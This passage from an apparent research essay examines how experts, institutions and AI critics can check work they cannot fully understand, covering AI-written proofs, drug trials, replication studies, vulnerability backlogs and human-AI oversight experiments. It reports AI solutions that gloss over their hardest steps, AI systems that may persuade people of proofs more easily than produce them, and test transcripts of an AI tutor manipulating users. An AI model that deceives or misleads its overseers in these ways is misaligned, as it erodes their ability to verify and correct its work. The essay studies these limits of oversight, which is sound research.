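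The organisers also told the referees to count an error or gap as minor only if they were so confident a competent mathematician could fix it that nobody would need to review the correction. One referee rated a solution "essentially flawless", while another rated the same solution "minor revisions". On a different problem, all three referees noticed that a solution relied on a theorem that was not in the paper it cited. The AI solutions often explained routine steps in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, so a referee who sampled steps at random would have judged the solutions too favourably.

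For its third round, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) again brought together thirty reviewers for two days, this time to grade five systems on ten problems. The best system passed nine and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed seven. A pass required an average correctness score of at least 0.5, which allows small, easily corrected errors, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's ten attempts cost $36, but grading took more than one expert-day per solution if every reviewer worked both days, so judges are now far scarcer than solutions.

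### The Kepler conjecture

Even a panel of experts can spend years checking a proof without being able to finish. In August 1998 Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, according to which no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the one grocers use for oranges. The proof relied heavily on computer calculations. Twelve referees reviewed it for years until they quit from exhaustion, Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. Their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The full proof did not appear in print until 2006.

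The panel had expertise, but its members still found it hard to check every step reliably. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) attributes this difficulty to the proof's many inequalities with "little internal structure". Mathematicians usually check a long argument by understanding why it should work and then looking hardest where it might not. A large number of unrelated inequalities gives them no such guidance, and a panel of twelve has the same difficulty as a single reader.

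Frustrated by the delay, Hales announced a project in 2003 to write out the proof so that a proof checker could verify every step. A large team finished it in 2014. While preparing for this work, the team found and repaired an incomplete argument in the published proof. The referees were thus right about the theorem and right not to claim complete certainty. The panel had no way to reduce its remaining 1% doubt, which is acceptable for most uses of a theorem but might be far too much for an AI design that could kill many people if it is wrong.

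### Nine mathematicians and the unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*, as n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing sets of points with at least n^(1 + ε) such pairs, for a fixed ε above zero. In one explicit version of the argument ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any positive constant is enough to disprove the conjecture.

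Nine mathematicians read the disproof of the unit distance conjecture and published a shorter version, with their individual comments, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The problem comes from discrete geometry, but the solution uses algebraic number theory, and few people know both well. Timothy Gowers wrote that he lacked the background in number theory to assess the disproof in detail. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew the relevant number theory, but he left it to others to say how much the result mattered. Noga Alon knew the geometric problem well enough to judge the result's importance.

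The nine signatures on this paper therefore don't amount to nine independent checks of every line. The check was still demanding, because somebody has to understand each step of a proof to rewrite and simplify it, whereas a referee can accept a step without fully understanding it. It also matters little that OpenAI itself approached some of the judges, because the proof is public.

Litt was convinced fairly quickly. The nine don't say how many hours they spent in total, but their paper came out in the same month as the result. Victor Wang attributed the smooth verification to the argument's short length, since the complete argument takes only a few pages and anyone with a graduate course or two in number theory can follow it. He thought people might have been less willing to put in the time if it had been somewhat longer.

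The panel could not settle how much credit the model deserved. The proof relies on ideas from earlier papers that it does not properly cite. Melanie Matchett Wood noted that mathematicians would normally assume a person who left out such citations had found the ideas independently, but that this assumption makes little sense for a model trained on the literature. She also warned that one correct proof does not show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong, and that it may often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one. The panel established that this proof was sound but learned little about the system's flaw rate.

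Others have since translated the disproof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version that assumes two older theorems without proving them. Its authors compared their wording of both theorems with the original sources by hand. An independent translation assumes the same two theorems, so both translations would fail if either theorem were wrong.

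### Five experts and Yang–Mills theory

Quantum Yang–Mills theory underlies physicists' account of the strong nuclear force, and for decades nobody could prove that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In October 2026 OpenAI presented an AI-written proof, complete with a Lean version. Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov agreed to examine it. Jaffe had helped write the official statement of the Millennium Prize problem on the theory, of which existence is one half. (The other half, a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", was not part of this result.)

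Because a computer had already checked the logic, the five experts could concentrate on what the theorem meant. On 3 November, they explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that they were comparing the Lean definitions and problem statements with the standard ones, and the Lean proof with the informal account. Two days later, Lausson reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026) that the committee hoped to publish the Lean version the following week, but that 1,147 pages would have to wait.

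The comparison revealed that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A proof checker would have accepted the weaker theorem, so the panel caught a problem that the computer could not. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, and finished with this first submission by 25 November, about a month after OpenAI's announcement. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

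The committee kept the material private while it worked, which angered many mathematicians. Part of the proof was still missing when it announced a release on 9 November, according to Lausson (2026) in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*. The five defended a short delay, arguing that readers should get a result together with an account of what it does and does not establish. But each week of secrecy kept out readers with different training who might have noticed something the five had missed. The committee eventually decided that a group should not set the rules for its own delays. It released everything else it held, marked as unassessed, and said it could not promise to review every further submission.

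### Work that belongs to no specialty

For both results, somebody could identify the right experts. The unit distance disproof combined fields that rarely overlap, but each field had its specialists, and the proof made clear which ones were needed. Wood believes the same group would have found a counterexample without AI if given a similar amount of time a month earlier, but nobody had a reason to bring them together before the proof existed.

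A panel can judge work that introduces concepts its members haven't seen before. For First Proof's June test, Sucharit Sarkar contributed a problem about a mathematical object that he and his collaborators had only recently defined. He expected the main challenge to be understanding the definition, after which the object's properties would be fairly easy to work out. Panel members can likewise learn the new concepts in AI work and then follow the argument, provided that the AI system defines those concepts in terms they already know and the argument is short enough.

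A treatment that acts through a biological mechanism nobody has studied is harder to judge, because its value doesn't follow from definitions. Specialists in neighbouring fields would have to judge it by analogy with what they know, and they may all use the same misleading analogy. Each could then be right less than half the time, with highly correlated errors, and a larger panel would only be more confident in the wrong judgment.

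The panel can still check the familiar parts, such as the chemistry or the statistics, and ask for predictions that an ordinary laboratory can test. It can also say that it cannot judge, which a developer with an evaluability ceiling should treat as a rejection. Over time, some members could become specialists in the new mechanism. But by Kahneman and Klein's conditions, no one should trust their intuition until they have seen the outcomes of many such treatments, and in medicine those outcomes take years.

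## Judgment by institutions over years

In August 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Five of the roughly 10,000 infants who received it in trials had developed intussusception, a dangerous condition in which one part of the bowel slides into another. So had one of about 4,600 infants on placebo, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Once doctors were giving the vaccine routinely, they reported 15 cases to a national database in less than a year. In July 1999 the government advised them to stop using it, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later studies put the risk at roughly one extra case per 10,000 infants. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

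Nobody involved understood the whole problem, and it is still unclear how RotaShield caused the condition. The people involved reached a verdict anyway, by a procedure that other institutions also use. They divided the claim among people who could each judge part of it. They then tried the product in use, recorded what went wrong, made somebody responsible for acting on those records, and revised the product or the rules. Doctors learned things from the vaccine's first year of use that experts could not have learned by studying the trial data for longer.

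### Failures an institution can learn from

This kind of correction works only if people can see a failure, trace it to a cause and survive it. Intussusception was easy to see because it sends infants to hospital, and fairly easy to trace because many cases came within two weeks of a dose.

Other failures go unrecognized even though their effects are visible. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors encainide or flecainide, drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did steady the heartbeat, and when a patient died, the death looked like an ordinary result of heart disease. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then randomly assigned patients to one of the drugs or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Years of experience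 had not revealed the harm because doctors had no comparison group and were judging the drugs by their effect on the heartbeat.

Tracing a failure to its cause usually takes preparation. Aircraft carry flight recorders, mechanics sign for each repair, and investigators collect the wreckage, so one crash can lead to a fix on every aircraft of the same type. The crash may kill everyone on board, but the airlines and manufacturers are still there to make the fix. A failure is survivable in this sense if it leaves people able to correct it.

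### What 3,000 patients cannot show

Drug trials proceed in stages, which limits how many people a bad drug can hurt. A Phase 1 trial gives a new drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, mainly to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests it on up to a few hundred patients for early signs that it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to a few thousand patients, and a regulator then decides whether to approve it.

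Simple arithmetic limits what these trials can show about rare harms. Suppose a drug causes some harm in a share *q* of patients. The chance that *n* patients take the drug without a single case is

(1 − q)^n.

The 95% upper bound on the harm's rate is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

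upper bound ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 patients in a trial take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the upper bound on the harm's rate is 1 in 1,000, so the trial cannot rule out a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000 or fewer. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a trial of this size will see no case about 74% of the time. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will suffer the harm.

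The 3/n rule also assumes that somebody would recognise a case. Heart attacks caused by a drug are harder to recognise, because patients also have heart attacks without it. Suppose 1% of patients would have one during the trial without the drug, and the drug raises this to 1.1%. With 1,500 patients in each group, researchers should expect 15 heart attacks on placebo and 16 or 17 on the drug. Chance will often move either number by four, so the trial is very unlikely to detect the difference, even though the drug causes one extra heart attack per 1,000 patients.

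Actual trials are often smaller than this. According to The Hospitalist, most of the pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. A trial that short can miss harms that take years to develop, however many patients it enrols.

### After approval

Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence after a drug goes on sale. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, manufacturers run further studies, and researchers search medical records for patterns. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports on a study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues, who followed 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They found at least one new safety event for 32% of them. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent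 kind on a US drug label), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals.

The 32% is not the share of approvals that were wrong, because doctors can often go on using a drug with more care after a boxed warning, and withdrawals were rare. The figure also leaves out harm that nobody reported or traced to the drug, and good drugs that the FDA rejected or delayed. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, Downing and colleagues recorded some of the flaws the FDA missed but could not measure its false alarm rate.

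Events were more common among drugs that received accelerated approval and among those approved close to the FDA's deadline. Reviewers may have missed problems because they were rushed. But accelerated approval is meant for serious diseases, and drugs for those diseases may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether rushing was the cause.

These findings make it important to say when an institution's verdict counts as final. A developer who treats a drug as judged on the day of approval relies on a weaker procedure than one who waits for ten years of use. Waiting catches more problems, but mostly because patients are exposed to the drug's risks during those years.

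### Eleven years for one pill

Insilico Medicine's executives say they identified TNIK, the enzyme that the drug rentosertib blocks, at the end of 2019. If everything goes to plan, regulators will approve the drug in September 2030, nearly 11 years later. The AI-assisted design took about 18 months of that time, compared with the two and a half to four years that Insilico says early-stage drug discovery usually takes. Even if AI had designed the molecule instantly, the same later steps would have put approval in early 2029.

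Most of the remaining time is spent finding patients and waiting. Proffitt reports that the company expects to need about 50 sites and to enrol the last patient by November 2028, more than two years after the first dose. That patient's treatment then lasts a year, and the company plans to apply for approval in March 2030. More sites might speed up recruitment, but they would not shorten the year of treatment.

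Even this trial will leave many questions unanswered. If all 320 patients took rentosertib and none suffered a particular harm, that harm could still affect almost 1 in 100 patients. Because some patients will take placebo, the trial could miss harms more common than that. Patients who want to continue after 52 weeks can join an extension study until the company applies for approval, which will provide longer experience of the drug but no placebo group for comparison. The earlier trial measured how much air patients could breathe out, and as with the measure used for encainide and flecainide, an improvement need not mean a longer life.

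Insilico's own researchers write in *AI Meets IPF* that none of the gains in speed matter unless the drugs prove safe and effective in Phases 1 to 3. But median survival with IPF is two to four years, so at least half the patients diagnosed when the Phase 3 trial began will probably have died by the planned approval date. The delay will have shortened some of their lives by years if the drug works, but the trial will have spared many other patients a useless or harmful treatment if it doesn't.

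### How well science corrects itself

Outside medicine, few sciences have a regulator, and hardly anyone has the job of retesting published results. In the early 2010s, the psychologist Brian Nosek and a large group of colleagues, the Open Science Collaboration, repeated 100 psychology studies. Their paper, published in 2015, matched the original results only 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). A later project repeated 50 cancer biology experiments on animals and human cells, and fewer than half held up.

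In April 2026, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reported a much broader test, covering 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields from economics to education. Each replication team tested a claim on evidence that the original researchers had not used, after other researchers had reviewed the team's plan. A replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. By this measure, 49.3% of the papers replicated, with each paper weighted equally. About 40% of the replications found no significant effect, and about 10% found one in the opposite direction.

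The effects also shrank, from a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the measured outcome, and one of 0.10 accounts for 1%. Small samples in the replications explain few of the failures, because the typical replication was almost certain to detect an effect as large as the original one. But the success rate depends heavily on the definition of success, and ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 ways of scoring the same project.

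One likely cause is a form of optimisation against the judge. Journals prefer significant results and careers depend on publication, so researchers have a reason to try analyses until one crosses the threshold. The replication team went through all 3,066 outcomes in 200 of the papers and found that 2,747 (89.6%) were significant. Even without cheating, journals will fill with errors that passed the standard test if many teams test false ideas and only the lucky ones publish.

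A failed replication does not show which of the two studies was wrong. Suppose a 2009 study used President Obama as an example in a question about political behaviour. A team repeating it today has to choose between Obama, the current president and the leader of the participants' own country. If the team gets a different result, the original may have been a fluke, or the choice of leader may matter.

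Coverage is a bigger weakness than any of these. The 164 papers came from a sample of 3,900, and the wider programme, which began in 2019, took 865 researchers. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded it partly because it hoped AI could learn to predict which studies deserve trust, making checking much cheaper. Without such a method, most papers in these fields will never be tested directly.

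That is less damning for science than it sounds, because scientists rely on some published results much more than others. A result that others build on gets many indirect tests, since their own experiments will tend to fail if it is false. Accepting only findings that several independent laboratories have confirmed is a much stronger procedure than accepting whatever a journal has printed. AI-written research would need the stronger procedure, and there would be far more of it than of the papers that scientists already fail to re-test.

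### More findings than anyone can check

According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), AI systems have made hypotheses easy to produce in large numbers, but testing them is still slow and expensive, and the gap is widening in most disciplines. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities. A longer list of ideas does no harm if scientists can tell which to test first, but often they can't tell which is right without experiments.

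One of the company's own examples shows how long it can take to check an AI system's hypotheses. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. When Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, the company's AI system for research, it produced five explanations within two days and ranked the team's unpublished answer first. Penadés could recognise the right answer because his team had already done the laboratory work. Another team with the same list would have had to run the experiments to find it. Automated laboratories may help in some fields, but they are expensive, and cells still take time to grow.

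Software shows the same imbalance in more detail. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to search for security flaws in widely used programs. Many of these are open source, so anyone can read their code, and their maintainers are often volunteers. Outside security firms check a share of the findings before Anthropic reports them. When Anthropic first published its running totals in May, it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 that maintainers had patched (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

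| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from about 6% to 12%, while the number still waiting for one tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week. If every outstanding report needs a patch, maintainers would take almost four years to finish at that pace, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

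The security company VulnCheck gives a harsher account. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the individual entries of Anthropic's public ledger, with just 15 added since early September. That number is probably too low, since VulnCheck has traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, because the ledger omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco make to their own software. But on either count, far more reports are waiting than maintainers have dealt with, and delay creates extra work. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months, and VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and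 fix the flaw first.

The judges also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. Yet *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, found that 19 of the 34 reports he looked at were not vulnerabilities. He confirmed six, all of low severity. Both results can be right, because Anthropic's 94.2% figure includes real bugs that a maintainer may decline to fix, for instance because an attacker could not normally reach the code. Anthropic also sends some reports to maintainers without any outside check. An earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), compared ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had scored. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical,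 while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers usually know better than security firms how much a confirmed bug matters.

Anthropic wrote in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It now offers maintainers a scanner so they can sort through findings themselves, which shifts work to them without reducing it. Some maintainers had already asked for slower reporting in the spring, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The same update describes much faster progress inside companies, which used a Claude tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The companies were repairing their own code, so they could approve and make changes without going through volunteers. Institutional capacity therefore depends on who has the authority and duty to act, as well as on how many people can check findings.

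### What institutions get right, and what they learn too late

Some of humanity's best-tested knowledge would fail any standard that required one person to understand it. Physicists have argued since the 1920s about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they accept the theory because its predictions keep passing tests. The calculated and measured values of the electron's magnetism agree to about one part in a trillion. One term in that calculation combines more than 12,000 contributions, which researchers evaluate by computer. Smallpox vaccination is an older example. Doctors judged it by its results for a century before anyone knew what a virus was, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated.

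These successes happened under favorable conditions. A physics experiment can fail without hurting anybody, and other laboratories can repeat it. With smallpox, people could easily tell who had caught it.

Institutions took decades to act on the dangers of leaded petrol. American companies began selling it in 1923, and public health scientists warned of the danger within a few years. US regulators only began to cut the lead content in the 1970s, and the last country to sell it for cars, Algeria, stopped in 2021. The damage to any one child's brain was usually too slight for parents or doctors to notice, and they could not trace it to petrol because lead also came from paint and pipes. For decades the industry paid for most of the research into its own product's safety. An institution can have specialists, journals and regulators and still fail to correct an error for fifty years if the people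 who record failures have a reason not to find them.

Some mistakes can no longer be corrected by the time institutions recognize them. In 1935, scientists working for the Australian sugar industry released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging the crop. The toads failed to control the beetles, spread across the north of the country and poisoned native predators that tried to eat them. The release is now widely considered a mistake, but there is no known way to reverse it.

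Drug developers deal with this risk by starting small. If a drug harms the first few dozen volunteers, the developers stop, and the rest of the population never takes it. This approach fails for anything that spreads by itself or that people can copy freely, because even a small release may be permanent. It also fails where the danger appears only at full scale. A trial with caged toads would have shown that they eat beetles, but not what they would do to a continent's wildlife. Some failures of advanced AI may be similar, with no safe trial to learn from. A developer who sets an evaluability ceiling by the institutional standard would have to forbid acts that can't be tried safely, however good the institutions are, unless somebody can judge those acts in advance by other means.

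## Judgment with help from AI critics

In the simplest version of the assisted standard, an AI critic points out possible flaws in a piece of work, and a person decides whether the flaws are real and whether to accept the work. The critic can be a copy of the system that did the work or a separate model trained to find mistakes. It can find a flaw in minutes that institutions may need years of use to discover, and it can examine plans that nobody could safely try out.

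### What a critic can add

Let *h* be the share of flawed outputs that the person would catch alone, and *c* the share that the critic catches. If they miss flaws independently and the person accepts every correct objection, a share (1 − h)(1 − c) of flawed outputs escapes both, so the pair's detection rate is

1 − (1 − h)(1 − c).

If a person catches half of the flawed outputs (h = 0.5) and the critic catches 60% of those the person misses (c = 0.6), the pair catches 80% and misses 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%.

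The pair catches fewer flaws if both tend to overlook the same ones, as happens on a panel whose members make correlated errors. Suppose the critic still catches 60 of the 100 flaws, but the person would have caught 45 of those anyway. The critic then adds only 15 to the person's 50, and the pair catches 65.

A person who has seen many false objections may start to dismiss correct ones. If they dismiss 30% of the correct objections about flaws they hadn't noticed, the critic helps them catch 10.5 more flaws on average instead of 15. They will also believe some of the false objections and reject sound work as a result.

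A critic can also lead the person to abandon a correct judgment. In this example, the critic misses five flawed outputs that the person would catch. If the critic's confident approval changes the person's mind on half of these, the pair catches 45 + 10.5 + 2.5 = 58 of the 100, fewer than the 60 the critic would have caught alone.

### Sandwiching

Researchers can measure these effects only if they know which outputs are flawed, and nobody knows this for work that is beyond every expert. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed practising on tasks that some people can still judge. In a *sandwiching* experiment, the model is better at the task than one group of people and worse than another. The less skilled group tries to get reliable work out of the model using any method except help from the experts, who mark the results at the end. For example, people without medical training might try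 to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a doctor or opening a textbook. The aim is to find methods that work on the first attempt, because no expert will be able to mark the work of a system that surpasses them all.

Anthropic ran a small version in 2022. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that was often wrong. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which participants couldn't read in the five minutes they had for each question. Anthropic used an answer key in place of the experts.

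| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or readers without a time limit (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People did better working with the model than either they or the model did alone. They learned to ask for separate facts before asking for an answer, and to distrust the model's arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. With the stories, one participant found that the most reliable method was to ask for a quotation containing the answer, which even a hurried reader could look up.

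The experiment was easier than real oversight because participants saw the right answer after each question and could learn which methods worked. It was also small. Five people worked on each kind of question, and the researchers dropped one from each group for doing too well unaided to count as a non-expert. The help also made people overconfident. When the four remaining participants' combined confidence on an exam question reached the maximum of 99%, they were right only 81% of the time.

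### From self-critique to CriticGPT

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested critics more directly in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained a model to summarise what a passage says about a topic and to criticise such summaries. Paid reviewers then listed all the flaws they could find in a summary, unaided or with up to eight of the model's criticisms to read. With this help they listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

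A longer list could mean that reviewers were accepting bad criticisms, so the researchers asked people to write misleading summaries with a flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers found the intended flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with help. The summaries' writers judged 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest. By the formula above, an independent critic with a detection rate of about 25% would produce the same gain.

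Saunders and colleagues also found that a model could often tell that a summary was poor without being able to name the flaw, and they saw no clear sign that larger models were closing this gap. A person can check a specific objection against the passage, but can do little more than trust or ignore a warning that doesn't name the flaw.

Two years later, another OpenAI team trained a critic for computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, called it CriticGPT and built it in three steps:

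- Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug.
- The same contractors compared several critiques of the altered code and rated them.
- The researchers used these ratings to train the critic by RLHF.

The inserted bugs gave the raters something definite to look for. Without them, a rater might have rewarded a critique that sounded expert but missed the main problem.

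The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. On code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a much lower rating. When a second person rated flawless-rated answers again without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating. The groups differ because the critic selected the answers in the first, but finding suspicious work is a large part of a critic's use.

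CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. Critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but also included more invented ones. McAleese's team could adjust this balance but did not know where to set it. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted comments and less often added any. The resulting critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented bugs. The contractors therefore mostly reduced false alarms, while CriticGPT determined how many bugs they caught together.

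The code in these tests was short, but bugs in large programs can be spread across many files and hard to find. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether models trained on the assisted ratings write better code. They warn that critics may remove some human biases while adding consistent ones of their own.

### When a team does worse than its better member

People working with CriticGPT caught no more than CriticGPT did alone, and this result is not unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one measured how well people, an AI system and the two together did at the same task. The paper reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

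The human-AI teams did better than people working alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse, by 0.23, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Most experiments asked people to choose between fixed options, and on those tasks the teams did worse than the better of the two by 0.27. On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the teams did better by 0.19. Few results came from creative tasks, and that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably was not.

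Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered even more. Teams gained 0.46 where people were better than the AI, and lost 0.54 where the AI was better. In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference on average.

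These experiments mostly predate today's language models, and few involved a critic that lists objections. The comparison is also demanding, because a manager has to know in advance whether the person or the AI is better. Still, someone overseeing an AI that outperforms people at the task is in the same position as the hotel-review judges.

### Choosing who answers

A person and an AI can also work separately, with a rule that determines whose answer to use. This could be more accurate than either alone if they make different mistakes and the rule selects the answer more likely to be right.

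In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested handing an AI checker's least confident verdicts over to people. Working at Google DeepMind, they used 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models, each to be judged accurate or not. The checker, which had a search engine, was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers ran the checker up to 50 times on each sentence and used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, people were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the checker. Using the human verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on these same sentences.

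Showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations for those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy further, to 91.3%. People used this evidence sensibly, but they relied on the AI too much when they also saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns about the same problem, noting that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to it. Once people had practised the task, even the quotations stopped helping, and more leading kinds of help made them worse at it.

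### Nine kinds of question

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this success extends beyond fact-checking. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering general facts, graduate-level science, logic puzzles, long stories and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. The AI judge was GPT-5-mini, which answered each question 20 times. The human judges were 420 people recruited online as fact checkers, with three to five answering each question. They could search the web and use AI tools, but were told not to rely on AI alone.

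The researchers dropped one source because the AI got 98.3% of its questions right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to learn how far to trust each side's stated confidence and to set cut-offs, and tested three main rules on the other 952:

- People answer if the AI's confidence is below a cut-off.
- People answer if the AI's confidence is below one cut-off and their own is above another.
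- People answer if the AI's confidence is below a cut-off and no higher than their own.

The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and a majority vote of people was right on 49.9%. The best rules reached 69.3%, four more correct answers out of 952 than the AI alone. The researchers estimated that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain this small, so the gain could easily be luck.

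People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule would have reached about 78%. The rules found few of these questions because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the transcripts about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. In one version, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy on the 122 test questions of this kind rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. About two thirds of the gain came from questions that the AI had answered correctly, where people improved from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where the AI was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, and their accuracy went from 19.3%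 to 24.6%, which could be chance.

In the other version, the AI split each question into parts and asked people about the parts it was unsure of. This helped with questions that required looking up several facts in turn, but this version got all 17 questions about deception wrong. One transcript showed an AI tutor trying to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI split the question about this transcript into ten questions about gardening, none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

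Human judgment was most useful on the unsplit transcripts. In one set, people scored 83.3% and the AI 81.7%, a difference of one question, but they noticed different things. People recognised attempts at manipulation, such as an assistant steering a conversation towards getting a researcher's email address. The AI was better at noticing technical threats such as suspicious links. In another set, people caught behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine work, such as a payment of the wrong amount. People also corrected the AI on some simple facts they could look up directly.

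These patterns come from small numbers of questions, and the judges were not specialists. Experts would probably have corrected more of the AI's mistakes in science. But GPT-5-mini is a small model, and a stronger one would make fewer mistakes for people to correct.

### More help, fewer corrections

In an October 2026 follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. The study focused on tasks that matter for safety, such as spotting dangerous plans and deceptive behaviour. People and AI were closer in accuracy than in the earlier study. Three people voting together were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so perfect routing, which sends each item to whichever would judge it correctly, would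 have reached 78.0%.

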